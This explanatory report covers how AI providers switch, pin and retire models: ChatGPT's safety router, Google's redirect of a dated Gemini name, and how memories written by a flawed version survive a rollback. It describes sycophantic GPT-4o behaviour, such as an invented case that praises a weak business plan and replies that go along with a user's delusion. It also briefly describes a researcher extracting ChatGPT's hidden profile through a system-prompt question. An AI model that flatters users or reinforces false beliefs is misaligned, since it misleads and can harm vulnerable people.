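OpenAI was now serving paying users a model it had criticized for handling vulnerable people badly. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. It would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

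OpenAI chose reasoning models because they spend longer working through the context before answering. It trains them with a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI said that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. Turley explained the main points:

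- The system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics".
- The replacement is a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.
- The router decides separately for each message, so a switch is temporary.
- ChatGPT says which model is active if the user asks.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional subject. A breakup or a sad scene in a novel could fit Turley's description but not the original one.

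On October 3, OpenAI changed where most of these messages go. It had updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognize distress better, and said the model now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. In those cases, a person in distress no longer had to wait for a slow model.

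### Objections to the switching

Users who had fought to get GPT-4o back complained the most. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* describes them as furious. Some accused OpenAI of treating adults like children and making a paid service worse, according to the news report *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Others objected to the secrecy. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called lex-au claimed that ChatGPT was secretly sending messages to an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety, without users' consent.

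That account is one user's unverified analysis. "Undisclosed" is too strong, because OpenAI had announced its plan 25 days before the date the user gives for the discovery. But OpenAI had mentioned acute distress and given no start date, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o for an emotional story had little reason to expect a different model.

Turley replied that the router resembled the one that already sent hard questions to reasoning models, and that OpenAI's aim was to give answers consistent with its Model Spec. The technique is similar, but the comparison doesn't address the complaint, because people who select GPT-4o, unlike those who leave ChatGPT on automatic, haven't asked it to choose a model for them. OpenAI also said that getting the system right would take time, and set aside 120 days from September 2, or until the end of the year, for improvements.

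Telling users only when they ask also falls short of the transparency Altman promised in August, because a user must first suspect a switch. Since the router decides message by message, the question "which model are you?" could go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply the user is asking about. OpenAI's statements do not explain how ChatGPT handles this. A small label beside each rerouted reply would have avoided the problem.

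On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to a reasoning model for questions that might need one. It said it wanted to maximize choice. Its note about the change doesn't mention sensitive messages, so the note is not evidence that the safety routing ended.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published no measurement of the router itself. The closest figures are in its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), which mainly concerns the model update of October 3 (a date confirmed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). The company estimated that undesired answers were 65% to 80% less frequent than with the GPT-5 version of August 15. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, it credited the 65% drop in undesired answers to "additional safeguards" as well as the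 new model, so rerouting may have contributed.

Another comparison is closer to what the router does for a GPT-4o user. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated answers by GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 to difficult conversations, between about 500 and 700 answers in each category:

| Subject | Users affected in a week | Undesired answers, updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated test score, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
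|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 39% fewer | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% fewer | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary conversations. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated scores look much better than the clinicians' ratings. A model can score 92% on OpenAI's own test and still give well over half as many undesired answers as GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations, according to clinicians. The two tests used different questions and baselines, but I would trust the clinicians' more modest figures over a score from a test that OpenAI designed around its own rules.

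### Missed messages and false alarms

Rerouting can help only with the messages that the system detects. If it catches a share $c$ of the sensitive messages, and switching models cuts undesired answers by a share $d$, the overall reduction is

$$\text{overall reduction} = c \times d$$

If we apply the clinicians' figure for suicide and self-harm, a router that caught every such message would prevent 52% of GPT-4o's undesired answers. One that caught 80% would prevent 42%, and one that caught half would prevent 26%. These estimates assume that the missed messages are no harder to answer than the others. The missed messages may well be harder, because someone who hints at a plan is more difficult to recognize than someone who states it. OpenAI has not published $c$.

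OpenAI could catch more messages by making the detector more sensitive, but it would then reroute more messages from people who are in no danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its October account and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 500 in a million. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, or about 11 false alarms for each real case. Both error rates are invented, but any detector for something this rare has the same problem unless it wrongly flags extremely few messages.

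An unnecessary switch does little harm if the second model answers well, so OpenAI can reasonably accept many false alarms to reach one person at risk. Unnecessary switches mostly hurt people who chose GPT-4o for its manner and use it for emotional subjects, because they are more likely than others to trigger the router and to dislike the replacement.

OpenAI handled a similar problem differently in January 2026, when it began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18. Misclassified adults could correct the mistake by verifying their age with a selfie. OpenAI's announcements about the safety router describe no comparable way to contest a switch.

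### What the second model inherits

The second model presumably receives the conversation so far, as the restored model does after a rollback. For example, GPT-4o might write thirty replies playing along with a user's claim that neighbors are sending coded signals. If the user's next message sounds frightened enough to trigger the router, GPT-5 has to disagree with all thirty replies.

OpenAI reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but does not say whether a different model had written the earlier replies. The model-switching experiments described earlier did not cover conversations like this one, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

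If the user's next message is something ordinary like "ok, thanks" and the router detects nothing sensitive in it, the conversation returns to GPT-4o, whose weights still have the tendencies that made OpenAI want to avoid it. GPT-4o's input now includes one careful reply, which may influence what it writes, but it also includes thirty less careful ones. Keeping the safer model for the rest of the conversation would reduce this risk, but it would also make every false alarm last longer.

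### GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the removal on January 29. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. In response, it had since adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

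The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand for GPT-4o. Free users could not choose the model, so its share among users who could must have been higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and even 0.1% of a few hundred million daily users would be hundreds of thousands of people. They got 15 days' notice, which is arguably short of "plenty".

Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with a user's own instructions. After that, no ChatGPT plan included it. Existing conversations continue with newer models, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* now lists GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro as the replacements. GPT-5.3 Instant came out only in March, so a user who reopened an old chat in February presumably got a different replacement first. GPT-5.1,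 one of the models OpenAI had made warmer for GPT-4o's users, left ChatGPT on March 11.

Messages that the router's detector missed could still reach GPT-4o until OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. GPT-4o's replies remain in old conversations, including any that encouraged a false belief.

OpenAI also left GPT-4o in the API. Willison had predicted in August 2025 that a small but determined group of users might move to other chat services that use the model through the API. OpenAI has described its safety router only as part of ChatGPT, so those users would get the original weights for every message, even sensitive ones, unless the other service added its own safeguard.

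## Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025: what a pinned version protects and for how long

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still call it through the API by a dated name. A dated name protects developers only if it keeps pointing to the same weights. In May 2025, Google pointed one of its dated names, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to a newer model.

### One name, three models

Google released the March 25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a free experimental model, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, and on April 4 added a paid version, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6 it released an update, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and began sending it requests made under the paid March name. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the switch near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a Google post about the new model's coding skills, and added that "no action is required".

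Google announced the switch only on the day it happened, and a long way down the page. Many developers called the switch silent, which is slightly unfair. Willison (2025) missed the announcement at first and rushed out an update to his software to support the new name. He disliked that a name with a clear date in it "can suddenly start pointing to a brand new model".

Google's changelog for the Gemini API shows what the March name led to over its lifetime:

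| Period in 2025 | Model that answered | Days |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 to May 6 | The March version | 32 |
| May 6 to June 26 | The May version | 51 |
| June 26 to December 2 | gemini-2.5-pro, the stable release | 159 |

Google announced in November that the shutdown date would be December 2. The name pointed to the March model for 32 of its 242 days, or about 13% of the time.

### What developers saw

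Every Gemini API response includes a field with the model version that produced it. Developers who asked for 03-25 found 05-06 in that field. One of them posted the evidence in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum started by the user H_Express.

A customer who didn't check the field could easily miss the change. In June, Google emailed customers that it would soon retire 05-06. One recipient asked in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) what would happen to 03-25, explaining, "We're using it." This customer had already been using 05-06 for about a month, unless they were on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, where Google had not redirected the 03-25 name.

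Others noticed immediately because their software broke. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and its reasoning counts toward the limit on output tokens. The response posted in the thread had 8,920 tokens of input and 17,112 tokens in total, so the output was

$$17{,}112 - 8{,}920 = 8{,}192 \text{ tokens}$$

Another developer in the same thread said the default output limit is 8,192 tokens, so the model had reached it. The developer who posted the response blamed longer reasoning. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens got one developer's software working again but did not shorten the wait. Another developer reported that request times had risen from 20 seconds to more than five minutes.

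Longer reasoning does not explain every failure. A second posted response used 1,823 tokens for reasoning and 507 for the answer, far below the default limit, and its status field showed a normal stop. The developer still found the text cut short and unusable.

Users disagreed about the new model's quality. Many found it worse at working with long documents and following instructions, and several missed the March model's willingness to disagree with them. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer called the update "nothing short of stunning" for creating and editing artifacts. One user was disappointed by the new model's results on a set of coding tests but found that it did very well when they reran the tests at a temperature of 0.5, so settings also mattered. Another noticed a decline before hearing about any update, which rules out suggestion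 as the cause but not chance.

These reports can all be true, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at one customer's task. Google's update took first place on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences among the web apps they build. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes earlier research that calls such cases "negative flips". If an old model solves 70 of a company's 100 test cases and a new one solves 75, but the new model fails eight of the original 70, the company has eight new faults despite the higher overall score.

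### Benchmark results under the wrong name

The redirect also affected people who publish model comparisons. Aider, a coding tool with a widely followed benchmark, had reported the cost of running the March model through its tests, and Google had promoted the figure. According to H_Express, Aider's team later found a mistake in its calculation but could not correct it, because requests for the March model now went to the May model.

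A test of how well models recall long works of fiction had a different problem, because it ran the same model under two preview names. In H_Express's account, the March model had scored 90% on texts of 120,000 tokens. The chart later showed nearly identical results for the two preview names, while the experimental name, which still pointed to the March model, kept its much higher score. Anyone who compared only the preview names would have concluded that the update had changed nothing.

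### Detecting a changed model

The version field is the simplest check, but it depends on the provider filling it in correctly. On Vertex AI the field showed no redirect, and H_Express wanted to confirm this independently. The test had three steps:

1. Set the temperature to zero and fix the random seed, so that repeated requests vary as little as possible.
2. Send the same prompts to each model name.
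3. Compare the text, the token counts and the log-probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token.

On Vertex AI, the 03-25 and 05-06 names gave completely different results, while 03-25 and the experimental March name gave identical ones. The match is the stronger evidence, because two different models are very unlikely to give every token the same probability. A difference is harder to interpret because the same weights can produce different numbers on different hardware, so a tester first has to measure how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed.

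The test showed that developers could return to the March weights by moving their software to Vertex AI. They could no longer use the free experimental name because Google had paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. H_Express suspected that people looking for the March model had caused the high demand, but offered no evidence. Google made this kind of test less dependable in July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and deprecated the temperature setting and two other sampling settings.

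Without log-probabilities, testers usually check whether answers are right or wrong, and random variation becomes a bigger problem. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security test on the next, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. They take this as a sign of unannounced changes to Anthropic's infrastructure.

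That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Suppose that a model gets a task right 80% of the time and never changes. The probability of three successes on one day, followed by at least one failure in three attempts on the next, is

$$0.8^3 \times (1 - 0.8^3) \approx 0.25$$

With 25 prompts, a few such reversals are to be expected. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. They also used Claude's web interface, where the product layer can change while the model stays the same.

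The best-known evidence of changing behavior is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues cite this drop as happening "without any version change", which describes only what a customer using the unpinned alias would have seen.

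The fall is also weak evidence about the model's programming ability. Critics objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the reply from running as it stood, even when the code was correct. However, if a company's software ran GPT-4's replies directly, the software would have failed until the company changed it to strip out the marks.

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what their software needs from a model and block any update that falls short. A company might require, for example, that more than 95% of generated database code passes its tests and that every JSON file (a common data format) is valid. This works well for a customer who decides when to move to a new snapshot. It could not have blocked Google's redirect, because the March name no longer led to the March model by the time a test failed. The customer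 could only switch to another model or platform.

Checking the customer's code would not have helped either. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues list failing to pin a version as one of nine poor practices, and they built a tool that scans source code for them. But a program that called gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 looked pinned to anyone reading its code.

### Whether the date was a promise

Google's defenders in the forum thread pointed to the word "preview". One wrote that 03-25 had never been a stable model and that newer models routinely replace preview models without notice. Another asked what people had thought "not for production" meant.

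H_Express replied that the complaint was about the date, because a developer who sees 03-25 in a model's name expects the model from March 25, even if that model is experimental. H_Express also argued that researchers need to know which model they tested, and that they rely on previews because stable releases can arrive months later.

H_Express initially granted that Google's documentation allowed both preview and experimental models to change without notice, which may have conceded too much. In Apidog's *All Model*, an unofficial copy of Google's documentation from about April 2025, the warning that Google can swap a model "without prior notice" covers experimental models only. The warning for preview models is that they may not be suitable for production use. The same page explains how to specify a particular preview version and uses gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 as its example. The developers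 therefore had good grounds for reading the name as fixed, although Google had never explicitly promised that it was. Google redirected the preview name, while the experimental name, which had the clearer warning, kept the March model until Google shut it down.

Google could have shut down the March preview name instead of redirecting it, which would have broken every program that used it. One developer in the thread would have preferred a shutdown, since an error is obvious at once and a changed model can take hours to diagnose. A casual chatbot can probably run on a similar model for a few weeks without much harm, but a program that compares legal texts is safer with an error, because nobody may notice that its answers have become less accurate. Google could have avoided both problems for a time by announcing the change in advance and keeping the March model available until the change took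 effect.

### Google's reply and later redirects

Google replied after eight days, judging by the thread's updated title. It thanked developers and said it would take their feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" into account. It did not restore the March model or say whether a date in a model's name guarantees anything.

Google gave developers more warning the next time. In June 2025, it announced about two weeks in advance that it would retire 05-06 on June 19 (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, 2025). By then it had released another preview, 06-05. 9to5Google (2025) reported that some people had noticed declines outside coding in the recent updates, especially compared with 03-25, and that Google was responding with changes to the model's style and structure.

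In June, some developers wanted to keep 05-06, which others had called a disaster in May. One had found it better than any other model at producing structured output for security work, and said that 06-05 invented things hardly related to the task. Another expected to spend thousands of dollars rerunning tests. Google postponed the retirement by a week, and the redirect took place on June 26, according to its changelog. The developers who complained in June may not have been those who complained in May, but both groups had adjusted their software to one version and had to start again with the next.

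Google has continued to redirect model names. On March 9, 2026, 11 days after announcing the shutdown, it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On October 8, it redirected two models it had released as stable, sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The changelog contains no earlier notice of either October change, though Google may have emailed customers.

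The October redirects are in one way more surprising than the one in 2025, because these models were not previews. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash just eight weeks before, with an introductory price meant to last until December 31. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded at the time that Google had announced no shutdown date. In July, Google's model guide had used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name, the kind Google recommended for most production software, though Google promised only that stable models "usually don't change". Neither name contained a date, so Google did not repeat exactly what developers had objected to in 2025, but a customer who followed its advice still got a different model.

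### How long a pin lasts

OpenAI's written policy is more specific and promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized variants, such as its chat and coding versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal compliance. Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

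OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its deprecation page does not explain the shorter period. If these snapshots count as generally available models, OpenAI gave half the notice its policy promises.

According to its guide, Google gives at least two weeks' notice for previews and for names ending in "latest", which move to each new release. Notice for the "latest" names comes by email. The guide sets no minimum notice for stable models, so on paper a customer who calls gemini-flash-latest has a firmer guarantee of warning than one who uses a stable name.

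Anthropic makes a firmer promise to keep the weights behind each name unchanged. A May 2026 claim that Anthropic had ended pinning is wrong, because undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 are still fixed snapshots. The name gemini-3.7-flash looks similar but did not stay fixed, so customers have to check each provider's policy to find out whether a name is pinned.

The time that a name keeps its own model varies enormously:

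| Name | Offered from | Own model until | Time | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | April 4, 2025 | May 6, 2025 | 32 days | Redirect |
| gemini-3.7-flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 56 days | Redirect |
| gemini-3.5-flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 142 days | Redirect |
| gemini-1.5-flash-002 on Vertex AI | September 24, 2024 | September 24, 2025 | 12 months | Shutdown |
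| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | Shutdown |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 26 months | Shutdown |

The start dates for OpenAI's models come from their names, and the start date for gemini-1.5-flash-002 comes from Google Cloud. Google does not always retire models quickly. In September 2026 it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said it would keep serving them until further notice, so gemini-2.5-pro, from June 2025, has outlasted Gemini 3.7 Flash. At OpenAI, choosing the dated name usually doesn't change how long access lasts. For example, the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 will shut down on the same day.

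After a model is shut down, requests to it fail. On Vertex AI, they typically return a 404 ("not found") error, according to Google Cloud. *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026) includes a log from a program that extracts text from scanned pages. On June 18, 2026, the program got this error from gemini-2.0-flash, which Google had shut down on June 1 after more than three months' notice. The next day it tried gemini-2.5-flash, which hit an output limit and returned incomplete text. A fallback model therefore needs testing before the primary model is shut down.

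A pinned model can behave differently before its retirement date, because pinning does not freeze the serving stack, the safety filters or the usage limits. In August 2025, for example, routing and serving faults at Anthropic made some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse, although the model's name stayed the same. Customers who test only when adopting a new version will miss such changes, which weekly tests can reveal.

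### A pin works in both directions

A customer who pins a version avoids bad updates but also misses repairs. Suppose two companies each send 1,000 requests a day to the same provider. Company A calls the alias, and company B has pinned version 1. On day 11 the provider moves the alias to version 2, which turns out to be flawed. On day 16 it moves the alias to version 3, which fixes the flaw.

| Days | Alias leads to | Bad replies a day, company A | Bad replies a day, company B |
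|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Version 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 to 15 | Version 2 | 100 | 20 |
| From 16 | Version 3 | 10 | 20 |

During the five bad days, company A gets 400 more bad replies than company B. From day 16 it gets ten fewer each day, so after 40 days their totals are equal, and from then on company B has the higher total. If the provider had pointed the alias back to version 1, company A would have got the same replies as company B from day 16, and its total would have stayed 400 higher.

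Company B does best if it tests version 3 and moves its pin once the results are good. It then avoids the flawed version and still gets the repair. This takes regular work, which a company that pins a version to stop thinking about it will probably not do.

A third company might have started on day 12 and pinned version 2 because it was the newest snapshot. After the provider announced a fix, this company would still get 100 bad replies a day. Everyone on the alias would get the fix, and the third company could reasonably believe the announcement applied to them too.

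OpenAI keeps some models in its API long after removing them from ChatGPT. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but API customers can call its snapshots until January 2027, 11 months later. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and will stay in the API until April 1, 2027. This gives developers more time to move their software, but until they do, it remains exposed to any faults in the old model.

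As of November 18, 2026, GPT-5.5, the model with the goblin habit, had no API shutdown date. If it gets the six months' notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models, developers can use it until at least mid-May 2027. OpenAI changed its training too late to affect GPT-5.5, so developers who stay on the model and want to avoid goblins have to add an instruction to their own prompts.

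## ChatGPT's memory: what stays in a user's account after a rollback

Rollbacks and pins determine which weights answer a request, but they do not change what an application has stored about its user. On April 10, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to a note added to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). By the time OpenAI restored the older weights, some accounts could already contain notes that the flawed version had written or that were based on conversations with it.

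### What ChatGPT stored in spring 2025

Saved memories are short, dated notes about the user. A user can ask for one ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), but the model usually writes them without being asked, using an internal tool called bio. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested copies of their data and donated them for research. Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed an explicit request. The true share may be higher, though clearly still a minority, because the researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store" and would have missed requests phrased in other ways.

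The model that answers the user also writes ChatGPT's saved memories, so a memory saved between April 25 and 29 may contain text written by the flawed version. The April 25 update also changed when the model saves memories, so the flawed version may have saved things that the previous version would not have saved.

The feature that OpenAI launched on April 10 worked differently. It built a profile of the user from past chats, which users could not open or edit. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got ChatGPT to print the profile by asking it about its own system prompt. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog, describes these sections:

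| Section | What it contained | Entries in his main account |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Dated notes, such as where the user lives | Not given |
| Response preferences | How the user seemed to like answers | 15 |
| Topic highlights | Summaries of subjects from past chats | 8 |
| User insights | Name, work, location and expertise | 14 |
| Recent conversations | A time, a few words of summary and the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies | About 40 |
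| Usage data | Device, subscription, share of chats with each model | 17 |

Rehberger reconstructed this from outside OpenAI, and the text ChatGPT printed sometimes contained made-up details. One overview listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He checked his results on two accounts and thought they were close to the truth.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got a similar profile from his own account. His prompt had listed the section headings, so their reappearance proves little, but the profile also included his town, his fondness for pelicans and his work on databases, which a model could hardly have produced by chance. OpenAI later confirmed the general design, a background process that draws on many chats.

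Users write custom instructions themselves, in ChatGPT's settings. In April 2025, changes to these instructions applied only to new conversations. On November 7, 2025, OpenAI made them apply to existing conversations too. A user who reacted to the flattery by adding "never praise me" would therefore have had to start a new chat to see any effect. Custom instructions would also have stayed in place after the rollback, so anyone who asked for harsh criticism that week and then forgot about it would have kept getting it from the restored model.

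Free users had only saved memories and custom instructions until June 2025, when OpenAI began giving them a lighter version of the new feature. The feature's April launch covered Plus and Pro subscribers but left out the European Economic Area and the UK, among other places, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*.

### How a note can outlive the weights that wrote it

In the notation used earlier, a rollback restores the old weights but keeps whatever the flawed period added to the user state, written here as $\Delta u$:

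$$p_{\text{old}}(y \mid s, u, h, x) \;\to\; p_{\text{flawed}}(y \mid s, u, h, x) \;\to\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid s, u + \Delta u, h, x)$$

The following example is invented, but each step fits what Rehberger found.

1. On April 26, 2025, a subscriber asks ChatGPT whether she should leave her job to sell candles by mail. The flawed version calls her plan exceptional.
2. It saves a memory: "User has an exceptional plan for a candle business and is ready to leave her job."
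3. On April 28 and 29, OpenAI moves ChatGPT back to the older weights. The memory stays in her account.
4. On May 10, she starts a new chat and asks whether to sign a two-year lease on a workshop. ChatGPT puts the memory into the system prompt, ahead of her question.
5. The restored model receives "exceptional" as a fact about her, with no sign that a faulty version of ChatGPT made the judgment. It may advise her on the lease without questioning the plan.

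The memory in the example would have done no harm if it had read "User is thinking of selling candles." Instead, it keeps the verdict but leaves out her costs and prices, so the restored model cannot check the plan unless it asks her for them again.

Nobody has published a count of such verdicts in real memories. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT, which suggests that most memories record facts rather than the model's opinions. But a grounded memory can still preserve the effect of flattery. If the candle seller had replied "Great, then I'm ready to quit", a note saying she was ready to leave her job would have been accurate.

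About half of the memories in the study (52%, as labeled by GPT-4o) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Dir.bg's *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си*, a Bulgarian news report on the study, gives a harmless example of ChatGPT recording a guess as a fact. A user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

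Flattery could also have entered the response preferences. If the candle seller had spent four evenings thanking ChatGPT for its encouragement, the background process might have added "User prefers enthusiastic, encouraging responses". That list followed an instruction to the model to use the preferences to improve its answers, so the restored model would have had something close to an instruction to flatter her.

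Some evidence suggests this was uncommon. The list of recent conversations left out ChatGPT's replies, so it could not pass on the praise directly. Parts of the profile also seem to have changed slowly. In late May 2025, several of the insights in Willison's profile covered only June to October 2024, although a topic summary ran to April 2025. He had worried that an occasional silly chat would have too much influence, but found the summary had "quite good taste" in what it kept. Four days of flattery may have had little effect on a profile built from a year of chats.

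### Conversations continued after the rollback

The candle seller might instead have reopened her April 26 chat on May 10. The flawed version's replies would still have been in the model's input. If she had then asked, "Which lease should I take?", she would have been assuming that the plan was sound. To answer well, the restored model would have had to question a plan she considered settled and contradict what appeared to be its own earlier replies.

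Unlike a one-line memory, the old chat contains her costs and prices, so the model has what it needs to judge the plan again. But the chat also contains pages of praise, which may influence the answer more than a single adjective would.

The old replies also stay in the chat when OpenAI later changes the model. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its paying users' ordinary chats to GPT-6 Sol. If the candle seller returned to her chat now, GPT-6 Sol's input would include the same praise that GPT-4o's did in May 2025. GPT-6 Sol is a much stronger model and may well be unaffected by it, but OpenAI has published no test of this.

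Starting a new chat clears the history, $h$, but if ChatGPT can refer to past chats, information from the old one may still reach the new one through the profile. Willison saw this when he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, which he had not mentioned in that chat. ChatGPT's explanation was partly that he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat an experiment in which a model guessed where a photo was taken, because the model already had information about where he lived.

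### What OpenAI said about memory and sycophancy

OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It gave no figures and did not describe the cases or how it had looked for a wider effect. "No evidence" could mean that a careful test found nothing or that nobody had run one. The feature that drew on all past chats was three weeks old, so OpenAI had little data on it.

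The statement also concerns a different situation from the one after a rollback. OpenAI seems to have been describing memory combined with the flawed weights. It did not say whether notes from those days could make the restored weights more flattering. (Later experiments measured how stored memories change answers, though not in this episode.)

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it reviewed, marked or removed any memories written while the flawed version was running. It listed the prompt edit, the rollback and several changes to testing, but no work on users' accounts. It may have done such work without announcing it. If it did no such work, any approving notes from that week stayed until the user deleted them or ChatGPT's memory system replaced them.

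### The memory system in late 2026

Saved memories went out of date. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system that relies much more on the background process, which it calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process learns from many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

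Users can now see more of what ChatGPT remembers about them. A summary page shows the main points in prose, and users can correct them. A list called Sources may appear below a reply to show which past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails contributed to it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can omit details and that Sources may not show everything that shaped a reply.

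Dreaming could help with leftover flattery. A better model might reread the candle seller's conversation and write a more sober summary, but it could also repeat the praise, because nothing in the conversation shows that the praise was a mistake. A model can easily infer from the date that a trip has ended, but it may not be able to tell a bad business plan from a good one until the business fails.

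The new system can also bring old conversations into memory for the first time. When the flawed version was replying to free users in April 2025, ChatGPT did not include their chats in its profiles. If a user never deleted those chats, the new system may draw on them more than a year later.

ChatGPT has also become better at following the preferences it stores. On OpenAI's own tests, the score for following a user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3% over successive versions of memory, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. This helps a vegetarian who wants recipes, but if the stored preference is for enthusiastic encouragement, it will also make ChatGPT flatter the user more consistently.

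Some users miss the older list because it let them find and delete wrong memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune argued that an automatic summary cannot preserve details and exceptions as reliably as the list. Another user in the thread reported more "affirmation-heavy, overly agreeable" replies since the change and could no longer tell which stored information was responsible. This is one person's impression, and a change in the model could also have caused it. A member of the forum's staff replied that OpenAI did not intend the summary to replace saved memories. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the old list, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

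### What a user can delete

No single control removes everything. The table is based on OpenAI's help page as of late 2026, except for the version history, which comes from OpenAI's release notes.

| Action | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that memory | The chat it came from, and mentions in other chats |
| Delete the source chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
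| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The chat, file or email that contains it |
| Turn off Memory | Stops ChatGPT from using memory to personalize replies | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules information learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | Past chats and saved memories |
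| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and turns Memory off | Past chats |
| Restore an earlier version of saved memories | Brings back an earlier version of what ChatGPT saved | Past chats |

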